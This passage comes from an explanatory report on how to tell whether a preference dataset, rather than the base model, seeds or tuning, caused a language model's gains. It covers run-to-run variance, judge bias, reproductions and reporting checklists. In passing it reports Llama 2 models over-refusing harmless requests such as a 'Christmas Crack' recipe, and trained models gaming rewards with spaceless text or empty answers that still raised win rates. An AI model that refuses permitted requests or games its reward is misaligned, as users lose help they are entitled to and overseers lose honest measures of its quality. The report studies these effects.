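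*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found very little variation, and its new method beat ordinary DPO by about ten times the standard deviation. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems and found more variation in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. In Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, the post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

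*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest variation. It studies online DPO, in which the model generates new preference pairs as it trains.

| Study | Model and training | Score | Training runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | Several models, DPO | Main tests | 3 | SD 0.3–0.5 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, DPO | GSM8K | 3 | SD 0.61 |
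| Li | Qwen 2.5 3B, DPO | GSM8K | 2 | 16.45 and 12.43 |
| Chang and colleagues | 1B models, SFT then DPO | Non-refusal rate | 2 per base model | SD 2.1 |
| Oh and colleagues | Gemma 2B, online DPO | Change on seven general benchmarks | 3 | SD 15.9 |

Gemma's average change was −9.55 points. That average and the standard deviation match what three runs would give if two barely changed the model's score and the third lowered it by about 28 points. When the team chose the pairs by a different rule, the average change was +0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.36. A developer who trained once with each rule would probably have seen no difference and missed the risk of collapse.

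An overall score can also hide variation. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two runs of a preference method called KTO scored 35.0 and 41.5 on one group of 200 questions, but both scored 14.5 on another.

Identical scores from repeated runs are a reason to check the code. Li's first three DPO runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored exactly 51.18 because the software did not use the seed when it shuffled the data. After Li fixed the bug, three new runs had different scores, averaging 49.08.

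Li's best-known result also shows how noise can hide real differences. In five runs each, none of 19 DPO variants significantly beat the original, though the best was 4.1 points ahead. Plain DPO had a standard deviation of 2.27 in those runs, which puts the smallest reliably detectable gap at about 4 points, even before correcting for the number of comparisons, rather than the one point Li estimates. The seed bug also affected many of these runs, so they are weak evidence that the variants are equally good.

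### How many runs does a comparison need?

The number of runs depends on the size of the gap, $\Delta$, and the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$. If a developer averages $n$ runs per dataset, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the measured gap to reach that threshold 80% of the time (known as 80% power), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting $\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

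$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\Delta = 0.13$, the formula gives $2 \times 7.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0169 \approx 83.5$, or 84 runs per dataset. For the 3.52-point gap, it gives less than one run. Chance differences between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.42 points, and the gap is more than eight times that. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives the rule that two single runs must differ by more than $2.77\sigma$, which here is 0.83 points.

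These are the runs needed per dataset for four of Djuhera and colleagues' gaps:

| Comparison | Gap | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO over UltraFeedback on Qwen | 0.13 | 84 | 335 |
| ORPO over UltraFeedback on Llama | 0.70 | 3 | 12 |
| TuluDPO over ORPO on Qwen | 1.04 | 2 | 6 |
| TuluDPO over HelpSteer on Llama | 3.52 | 1 | 1 |

The value of 0.3 is an assumption from the low end of the DPO studies, and doubling it would quadruple the number of runs needed. Reinforcement learning can be much noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points, so detecting even a 2-point gain would take about 99 runs per setting.

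The formula also treats $\sigma$ as known, but a few runs give only a rough estimate of it. A standard deviation of 0.3 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 1.9. An experiment planned around such an estimate may need several times as many runs as the formula gives.

The questions and the judge add further error. Repeating the training can't reveal the error from the questions, because every model answers the same ones. Wang found that the standard error of the gap between two similar models is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is their accuracy and $N$ is the number of questions. At 50% accuracy and with one answer per question, a 0.13-point gap would need more than half a million questions to be significant. So even 84 runs per dataset would show only that ORPO is better than UltraFeedback on these benchmarks.

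### Who chose the settings?

Poorly chosen settings can do more harm than poorly chosen data. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* tested combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ on Qwen3 models of five sizes. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84% of head-to-head comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint by only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint.

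Other studies found smaller but still important effects. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.80 cut DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.2 to 6.6. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), accuracy ranged from 70.1 to 73.7 depending on $\beta$, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6. But sensitivity depends on the task. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences when training a small model to recognise paraphrases.

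$\beta$ and the learning rate also interact. $\beta$ multiplies the DPO gradient, so under plain gradient descent a lower $\beta$ also slows learning, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out. A search over $\beta$ with one learning rate may therefore select a value for its effect on training speed rather than for how strongly it penalizes drift from the reference model.

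Using identical settings for every dataset can favour the dataset they were chosen for. The Qwen3 study tested nine combinations of settings on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, then repeated them on UltraFeedback from the same SFT checkpoints. For the smallest model, the same combination was best on both datasets. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best combination on Dolci was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. Each combination had only one training run, so noise may account for some of this reversal. Still, the result is a reason for caution about comparisons with mostly fixed settings, such as *OpenDataArena*, and about Djuhera and colleagues' main experiments, which used settings from TuluDPO's developers.

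Tuning each dataset separately avoids this problem but can favor the dataset that gets more tuning runs. Suppose two datasets are equally good, every setting works equally well, and $\sigma$ is 0.6. A developer who tries 16 settings on a new dataset and reports the best result will overstate its score by about 1.1 points on average. If the older dataset gets only one run, the new one will appear better by that same average amount.

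In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the best of the team's 16 models was trained on 2,600 examples, which suggested that this amount worked better than 2,000. When the team retrained with three new seeds at each size, the models trained on 2,600 examples did slightly worse on average.

An equal search budget deals with both problems. Every combination of model and dataset gets the same number of trials over the same range of settings. The developer picks each combination's best settings on separate validation questions, then retrains with them using new seeds for the final score. Ahrabian and colleagues did the search part of this procedure for reward models, trying ten learning rates per model.

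The search does not have to use much compute. In the Qwen3 study, the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Trying nine settings for 30% of the training would take about as much compute as 2.7 full runs.

An equal tuning budget can still be unfair if the range of settings tried suits one dataset better, or if developers select settings using the wrong measure. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the settings with the lowest validation loss had the worst chat results. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for knowledge and reasoning tests was five times the best one for chat.

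Comparing datasets under fixed training settings shows what happens when a developer changes only the dataset, while an equal search over settings for each dataset shows how well each can do with the same tuning effort. If one dataset does better in both comparisons, unequal tuning probably isn't the reason.

### Length, style and the judge

On many chat benchmarks, a language model judges which of two answers is better. Random mistakes by this judge make the difference between two models look smaller. If a model should win 60% of comparisons and the judge gets 15% of them wrong at random, the measured win rate will be 57%.

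A judge's consistent preferences are a bigger problem than chance variation, because more runs make the result more precise without removing the bias. If a dataset's chosen responses tend to be longer than its rejected ones, DPO can teach a model to write longer answers. A judge that favours length will then score those answers higher, and the dataset will appear to have improved quality. Style can have the same effect, including on human judges, as it did when people rated Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models.

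Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced a correction for length in 2024, which AlpacaEval 2 uses for its length-controlled win rate. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{judge prefers the model}) = \sigma\big(a + b\tanh(\Delta L/s) + c\,d_x\big)$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss, $a$ is the model's advantage over a fixed baseline model, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is a scaling constant, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

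In the *LSC-DPO* results, DPO's ordinary win rate fell by 11.9 points and its length-controlled win rate by 10.5 when $\beta$ rose from 0.01 to 0.10, so length explains little of the drop. The length correction raised the win rate at every $\beta$, probably because the model's answers were shorter than the baseline's.

Length control corrects for headings, lists or a confident tone only to the extent that they correlate with length. It can also penalize longer answers that are better because they contain more useful information. Reporting average length next to the win rate helps readers judge whether length explains the result. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, one method won 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO with answers about 4% shorter, so a preference for long answers can't explain its lead.

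Sometimes response length alone is enough to show that a win rate is meaningless. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with the reward model Beaver-7B as the judge, responses averaged 206 characters at the start. By the end, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate against the starting checkpoint had risen from 50% to over 70%.

A second judge can catch some of these errors. In the Qwen3 study, two judges from different model families ranked nine settings in nearly the same order for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers were too similar to tell apart. High agreement makes it unlikely that one judge's bias produced the ranking, but both judges could still be biased towards the same style.

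## What can outsiders check when models or data are not released?

Outsiders can measure a dataset's effect only if they have the dataset, because they need to train a model on it. They can check the developer's own result if the starting checkpoint is also public, and can still test whether the data helps other models if it isn't. When the data is private, they mostly depend on the developer's comparisons, some of which separate the data's effect from the base model's strength much better than others.

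| Public | Example | Claims outsiders can test | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model | Tülu 3, Olmo 3 | The data produced the reported gain; a particular part of it mattered | Retrain the starting checkpoint on the full data, on a rival dataset, and with parts removed |
| Only the data | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | The data helps other models; the labels are sound | Train several public models on it and on rival datasets; relabel a sample |
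| Only the model | Meta's Llama 2 | Post-training as a whole improved the model; private data was necessary | Compare the base and chat versions; train the base model on public data |
| Neither | OpenAI's InstructGPT | The finished model behaves as described; the general finding holds elsewhere | Query the model while it is available; repeat the design with new data and another model |

### Neither public: InstructGPT

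Every model in OpenAI's main InstructGPT comparisons started from GPT-3. The best-known result of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had the advantage in size, so a stronger base model can't explain this preference. The cause must be the post-training, though this comparison doesn't show which part of it.

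The team also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks written as instructions. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. These figures reflect differences in both data and training method, because InstructGPT had preference training and the other two models had only SFT.

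OpenAI's SFT model gives a fairer comparison. OpenAI trained it on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained the FLAN and T0 models on about a million examples each. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the T0 model won 26.8%. All three share a base model and a training method, and OpenAI used the same reward model to pick a checkpoint from each run, so most of the gap probably comes from the data.

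That is good evidence that the choice of SFT dataset affects one model's performance on the kind of requests OpenAI's customers sent. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, although from different customers. About 57% of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while FLAN and T0 are weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification. A different mix of requests could shrink the gap.

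The evidence about the preference data is weaker. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time, so preference training helped. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't test another preference dataset, so the paper doesn't show that OpenAI's comparisons were better than anyone else's. They did check whether the labels reflected only the preferences of particular annotators. Reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside the training data with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training data.

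OpenAI published samples of the models' answers to public tests, but not the preference data or the weights. Outsiders could regrade those answers and catch a biased evaluation, but they couldn't retrain anything.

### Only the data public: Anthropic's comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a better-controlled test of preference data. Anthropic had collected helpfulness comparisons in three batches as its models improved. The responses in the first batch came from an early chat model. For the second, a reward model picked the best of several responses, usually 16. The last batch used models already trained with reinforcement learning.

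The team then trained two 52-billion-parameter models with identical settings, one on about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and the other on an equal-sized mixture of all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. In an earlier comparison, the newer model had about 20% more data and better settings, so the team ran this experiment to rule out both explanations.

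The experiment supports the claim that the mixture was better than the first batch for Anthropic's model, though with only one run of each. It doesn't show why the mixture was better. Bai and colleagues say that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved, so the later batches may have had better labels as well as better responses.

Anthropic released the comparisons but not the 52-billion-parameter models. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the experiment on the original models, but they can repeat it on another model because the release keeps the three batches separate. They can also judge the labels themselves. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample, which is a weakness of the dataset whichever model is trained on it.

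Other groups have trained on this data with some success. Rafailov and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B with DPO, and GPT-4 rated the resulting model's replies above the dataset's chosen replies. Meta included the dataset in the training data for Llama 2's reward models, which ranked 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness test pairs and 74.7% of its harmlessness pairs correctly. *Llama 2* (2023) says the team saw no harm from adding public preference data, but does not compare scores with and without it.

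These results show that other models can learn from Anthropic's labels, but not that the dataset is better than other preference datasets. The 2024 comparison of 14 preference datasets also included Anthropic's data, and it found that human-annotated data generally performed worse than synthetic data.

A failure on a small model would be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's experiments, training on these comparisons raised the average score on general benchmarks for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models and lowered it for smaller ones, when the prompts contained no worked examples. The 52-billion-parameter models wrote nearly all the responses being compared, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this may have made the data better suited to those models. An outsider who tested the data only on a one-billion-parameter model might see only lower scores.

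### Only the model public: Llama 2

In a passage headed "Quality Is All You Need", Meta's Llama 2 report says that results "notably improved" when the team set aside millions of SFT examples from other sources and used fewer, better ones from its own annotators. The team reports stopping after it had collected 27,540 examples. The passage gives no scores, and even with scores the comparison would not isolate quality, because the source and size of the data also changed.

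Meta also collected 1.4 million preference comparisons, which it kept private. Meta's report compares reward models trained partly on them with public reward models. On Meta's own helpfulness test, Meta's reward model scored 63.2% and one from the Open Assistant project scored 53.8%. On Anthropic's helpfulness test, Meta's lead was less than half as large, at 72.0% to 67.7%. Meta's reward model started from a Llama 2 chat model, while Open Assistant's started from DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. Because both the data and the starting model differ, neither lead measures the value of Meta's comparisons alone.

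The Llama 2 paper reports a more informative experiment on safety data. Each run fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, safety scores rose and helpfulness scores stayed about the same. The models also more often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as one for a recipe called "Christmas Crack".

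The experiment is reasonable evidence that the safety data caused the change. However, Meta scored safety with its own reward model, trained on the same kind of annotations, so the scores mainly show that the chat model learned what Meta's annotators rewarded. The experiment also didn't compare Meta's safety data with another dataset, so it can't show that Meta's was unusually good.

If the base model is public but the developer's data is private, outsiders can partly make up for the missing data by training the base model on public data and comparing the result with the developer's chat model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 in *Tülu 3*. At 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 averaged 65.1 on the team's benchmarks, and Meta's Instruct model averaged 62.9. At 70 billion, the averages were 76.2 and 74.1.

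The base models are the same, so these differences come from post-training. At 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3's lead came mostly from safety, chat and recall of obscure facts, while Meta's model did better on coding and general knowledge. The Tülu team chose its recipe using these benchmarks, which probably helped its scores. But the results are close enough to show that Meta's private data was not needed to reach roughly this level.

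Even this test is impossible when a developer releases only the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public base model.

### Adding data to a public chat model

Many papers test a new preference dataset on Llama's Instruct models. Meta released these models' weights but not the preference data used to train them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new preference annotations, trained a reward model on all the preference data gathered so far, and ran DPO on the latest batches.

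Let $m$ be the checkpoint before any preference training, $H$ the hidden preference data and $D$ the new dataset. A paper that trains the Instruct model on $D$ measures

$$S(m, H+D) - S(m, H)$$

and not $S(m, D) - S(m)$, the gain from using $D$ alone. The measured gain will be smaller than the gain from $D$ alone if $H$ already taught most of the same things. It will be larger if $D$ works well only on a model that has had earlier training, as happened when the same safety data made Mistral-7b-Instruct less toxic and its base model more toxic.

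Measured gains on these models vary widely. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled preference pairs by comparing the probabilities that a stronger and a weaker language model gave to each response. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 17.8 points, to 40.7. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 63.2. The two studies' measures are too different to compare directly, but the first result shows that a model trained on unreleased preference data can still have plenty of room for improvement.

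Both results are useful to people who already use those Llama models. They don't show what either dataset would do for a model without Meta's preference training. Comparing two datasets on the same Instruct model is still fair, but the result applies only to that model. If Meta's data resembled one of the two datasets, that dataset would seem to add little.

A developer could measure the effect of earlier preference training by taking two checkpoints from an open recipe, one from before preference training and one from after, and training both on the same new dataset. Malik and colleagues did this for reward models using Tülu 3 and found that earlier preference training made little difference, but it might matter more for chat models.

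### Rerunning, retraining and repeating

A "reproduction" can mean quite different experiments:

- Rerunning the code uses the same data, starting checkpoint and settings. It needs a complete release, and a different result points to a bug or a missing detail.
- Retraining on the same data keeps the starting checkpoint but uses a new seed or newly written code. A different result suggests that the original depended on luck or on some detail of the software.
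- Repeating the finding on another model tests whether it is general. A different result may only mean that the data and the model interact, so the original could still be right.

In 2020, OpenAI used human preferences to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and found that larger models wrote better summaries. It released the preference data and a finished 1.3-billion-parameter model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the finding in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They wrote new code and trained Pythia models of three sizes on the same data, with four seeds for each size. They used a single learning rate throughout, while the original study had searched for good learning rates at every stage.

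The finding held up. Summaries improved with model size, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger Pythia models also beat OpenAI's released model, but they have at least twice as many parameters, so their win is weak evidence that the new training was as good as the original.

Two of the smallest model's runs earned high rewards by producing long strings of words without spaces, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Someone who had trained that model once, with an unlucky seed, might have reported that OpenAI's result did not replicate.

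Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that a faithful reproduction has to get right. For instance, OpenAI's paper misstated the formula for the starting values of the reward model's last layer, and only the code had the correct version. Another detail is the choice of padding token, the filler that makes all examples in a batch equally long. If it is also the end-of-text marker, the model may never learn to stop generating text.

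Software can change results even when the data and settings are identical. Lambert and colleagues noticed that their SFT models scored lower than models trained with other software. They traced most of the gap to the way a popular library averaged the loss. Suppose two answers have $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and total losses $l_1$ and $l_2$. Processed together, their average loss is

$$\frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

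which counts every token equally. Processed one at a time to save memory, it became

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

which counts every answer equally. With answers of 10 and 1,000 tokens, each token in the short answer then has 100 times the weight of a token in the long one. Two groups could train the same checkpoint on the same dataset and, without knowing it, give its examples very different weights.

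### Has anyone replicated a claim about preference data?

Tülu 3's preference mixture has the best replication record of the datasets covered here. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues reported that their best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 on the 70-billion one. In 2025, Djuhera and colleagues found the same order on different benchmarks, with the Tülu mixture 2.6 points ahead of UltraFeedback on Llama 3.1 8B and also ahead on the other seven models.

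The Llama result is close to a retraining, and the other seven results repeat the finding on new models. Together they make it fairly safe to say that the Tülu mixture is better than UltraFeedback for models of this size. The reason is less certain, because the mixture has over four times as many pairs and its size may explain the difference.

Retraining has also produced disagreements. For example, Shao and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about clipping. There is less evidence from 2026. Outsiders are training other model families on Olmo 3's preference data, as in the study of DPO settings on Qwen3 models, but that study compared settings and was not designed to test Olmo 3's claims.

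### What Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 release

The Allen Institute for AI built both of these open recipes. They differ mainly in their base models, since Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 from the institute's own models.

| Stage | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 | What outsiders can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Meta's weights, without the data | Weights, intermediate checkpoints and data | The pretraining data, for Olmo 3 only |
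| SFT | Data and checkpoint | Data and checkpoint | The SFT data or the base model |
| Preference training | Data and checkpoint | Data and checkpoint | Prompts, responses, labels, size and mixture |
| Reinforcement learning | Data, final model and reward model | Data and final model | Whether a gain from preference data survives this stage |

Both releases include the training and evaluation code, and Olmo 3's also includes training logs. Outsiders with access to the pretraining data can check for contamination directly instead of inferring it from a model's behaviour.

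In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues also credit their preference data, built on Geng and colleagues' method, with extending the model's reasoning beyond what SFT could provide and preparing it for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can test this claim, unlike the one about Llama 2's annotations. They could take the released SFT checkpoint, train one copy on Olmo 3's preference data and another on an equal amount of other data, leave a third unchanged, and then give all three the same reinforcement learning.

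With access to both models and data, the Tülu team could test separately how the judge, the number of preference pairs and the base model affected results. When five language models labelled the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the models trained on those labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3, so the choice of judge hardly mattered. Enlarging UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing its existing responses in new ways left the average score about the same, although adding pairs with new prompts did help. Changing the base model had a much larger effect. After supervised fine-tuning on the same data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on the MATH benchmark and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4.

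One of their results would have been easy to leave out. While tuning the 70-billion-parameter model, the team tried two preference mixtures with more than one learning rate:

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 0.0000002 | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The final mixture wins by 3.2 points at the lower learning rate but loses by 1.6 at the higher one. If the team had tested only the higher rate, it might have rejected the mixture it eventually released. Some of the reversal may be noise, since the averages ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 when the team repeated SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model with three seeds.

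That spread also affects what counts as a successful replication. The team released its best SFT run, which scored 72.6 at this size, while the three runs averaged 71.5. Someone who retrained the model and scored about a point lower would have reproduced the typical result. At 8 billion parameters the problem almost disappears, because five seeds all scored between 59.8 and 60.1.

Even open releases can include data that outsiders can't reproduce. GPT-4o rated the responses in Tülu 3's preference data, so outsiders can train on those ratings but can't recreate them if OpenAI withdraws the version used.

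Repeating DPO costs far less than repeating a full training run. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost \$2.75 million to train, at \$2 per hour for an H100 GPU. Pretraining took 47 of the 56 days. Few outsiders could afford to repeat that run. DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 10 hours on eight H100s, which would cost about \$160 at the same price. Repeating DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about \$2,400.

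## What do reporting checklists require, and what do they miss?

Most reporting checklists require authors to describe their experiments, but not to show that their comparisons are fair. Authors can therefore meet every relevant requirement of the best-known machine learning checklist and still credit their dataset with a gain that came from a stronger base model. The checklists still help, because readers can spot this error only if authors say which models they used.

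### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they leave out its checklist. The 2026 version has 16 questions, which authors answer with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and a sentence or two of justification. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with accepted papers. Five of the questions matter most for working out what caused a gain:

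| Question | What NeurIPS asks for | What authors can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Enough detail to reproduce the main results, or another way to verify them | Any run that separates the data from the model |
| Data and code | Open access, with scripts for the new method and the baselines | The data and code, if they explain why |
| Experimental details | Data splits, training settings and how the authors chose them | Whether the baseline received as much tuning |
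| Statistical significance | Error bars, and the kind of variation they capture | Variation between training runs |
| Compute | Compute for each run and for all the experiments | How much of it went to each dataset |

NeurIPS generally does not treat a "No" on its checklist as grounds for rejection, and it accepts high compute requirements as a reason for leaving out error bars. It is stricter about reproducibility, where it warns authors that reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to generally reward authors for being open about limitations. This leniency makes sense because authors would be tempted to answer "Yes" dishonestly if reviewers punished every "No".

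*SHARP* (2025), which presents a method for generating problems to train reasoning models, answers "No" to the checklist question on statistical significance. Its justification states that the main results have no error bars or significance tests, but doesn't explain why.

Even when authors answer "Yes" to this question, readers may not learn how much scores vary between training runs. Authors can choose which variation their error bars capture, as long as they state it. The narrow intervals in the EMERGE study would qualify, even though they leave out variation between training runs.

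The compute question comes closest to revealing unequal tuning. A team that tuned far more for its own dataset than for an older one should disclose that the project used more compute than the published experiments, but not that nearly all of the extra went to its own dataset.

Three other questions help identify what went into a model or dataset. Authors should state which version of each existing model or dataset they used. This would have helped with Notus, whose starting checkpoint kept its name after Hugging Face retrained it. Authors who hired annotators should include the full instructions they gave them. They should also declare any language model used as an important part of their method, which presumably includes one that wrote or labelled the preference pairs.

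### Datasheets, model cards and REFORMS

The NeurIPS handbook also recommends two documentation templates. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for dataset creators. The ones most relevant to preference data concern who collected and labelled the examples, how the creators cleaned them, and what errors they know about. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed, cover a model's version, training data, training method and test results.

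A datasheet describes one dataset and a model card describes one model, so neither contains the comparison needed to support a claim about a dataset's effect. Readers can still learn something by comparing two model cards, as the example of Zephyr and Notus showed.

REFORMS, a 32-question checklist by Kapoor and colleagues for scientists who use machine learning, has stricter requirements for comparisons. Authors have to justify their choice of baselines, describe their tuning, and explain how they dealt with duplicates between training and test data.

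Checklists often borrow from one another, so a gap in one can easily pass to the next. The NeurIPS (2021) checklist took some of its wording directly from earlier checklists and documentation templates. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for major language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one.

NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from another language-processing conference, also includes an item for the number of parameters in each model. This would show readers when models differ in size, but models of the same size can also give very different results, as the Qwen and Llama reward models did.

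### Scoring companies on transparency

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. The indicators most relevant to preference data and model origins are:

- the models from which the main model derives, including any teacher model;
- all the stages of training and the objective of each;
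- the five largest sources of new human-written data, and the instructions given to the workers;
- the five largest sources of synthetic data, and the purpose of each;
- the overlap between training data and test questions;
- the measured effect of safety measures added in post-training.

No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data, so outsiders can't rule out memorised answers. The indicators for data sources rank them by volume, so a company could list its five largest without mentioning a small preference dataset that had a big effect.

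The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall probably overstates the loss of transparency, because the two editions covered different companies. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team also made several indicators stricter. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

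### Do checklists change what authors report?

NeurIPS first used a reproducibility checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2020), a report on that year's programme, found that 34% of reviewers considered the answers useful for judging a paper. For many questions, papers with a "Yes" answer were more likely to be accepted. Careful authors probably write better papers and also have more to report, so this doesn't show that the checklist improved the papers.

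*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that reporting rose on 8 of 10 items after language-processing conferences introduced a checklist, then levelled off over the next year. The earlier figures came from manual checks of papers and the later ones from authors' own answers, so some of the rise may be due to authors rating themselves generously. About 77% of reviewers at two of these conferences found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

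The largest audit is less encouraging about the effect of checklists. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven things, including code, open datasets, hardware and experimental setup. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but much of this improvement came before the checklists.

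To look for an effect, the team compared how fast each of the seven rates was rising at each conference before and after that conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Only 15 of the 35 rates rose faster afterwards, slightly fewer than chance would predict. The test is limited because some rates had little room left to rise and one conference had only two years of data after its checklist.

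In the published figures, five of the seven rates sped up at NeurIPS, compared with 10 of 28 at the other four conferences. NeurIPS was the first of these conferences to adopt a checklist, so the checklist may have had a real effect there, although five out of seven could easily be luck.

Hardware was the only item whose reporting improved faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing their hardware had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year and then rose by 11.7. Checklists may work best when complying takes almost no effort. Naming a GPU takes one sentence, but most of the evidence needed to separate dataset quality from base model strength requires extra training runs.

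Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. The estimate is rough because it relies on an earlier study in which other researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data, and 5 of 15 with open data only. "Reproducible" here means that someone who follows a paper's documentation reaches the same conclusion, which can happen every time even if the paper's comparison is unfair.

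### How an unfair comparison can pass

In the earlier made-up table, dataset A was better than dataset B on both models. Suppose B's creators write a paper about it. They train Model 2 on B and score 66. For a baseline, they follow A's published recipe, which uses the weaker Model 1, and score 50. They train each model with five seeds, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. They also release all the data, models and code, list every setting and report all their compute.

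These researchers could truthfully answer "Yes" to all five questions in the NeurIPS table. Their 16-point lead is more than 12 times its standard error, so luck can't explain it, and anyone who reruns the code will get roughly the same lead. Yet B is the worse dataset on both models. The error bars show the precision of the combined effect of the model and the data, which makes the wrong conclusion look more convincing.

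Another NeurIPS question gives reviewers a better chance of catching the mistake. It covers whether the paper's main claims match its results and reflect how well those results are likely to generalise. People who make this mistake rarely realise it, so they would probably answer "Yes" here too, but a reviewer could object that the results support a claim about the whole recipe and not about the dataset.

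The REFORMS question about baselines is more direct, but the researchers would have the reasonable-sounding reply that they used the older dataset exactly as its creators recommended.

### Calls for stronger evidence

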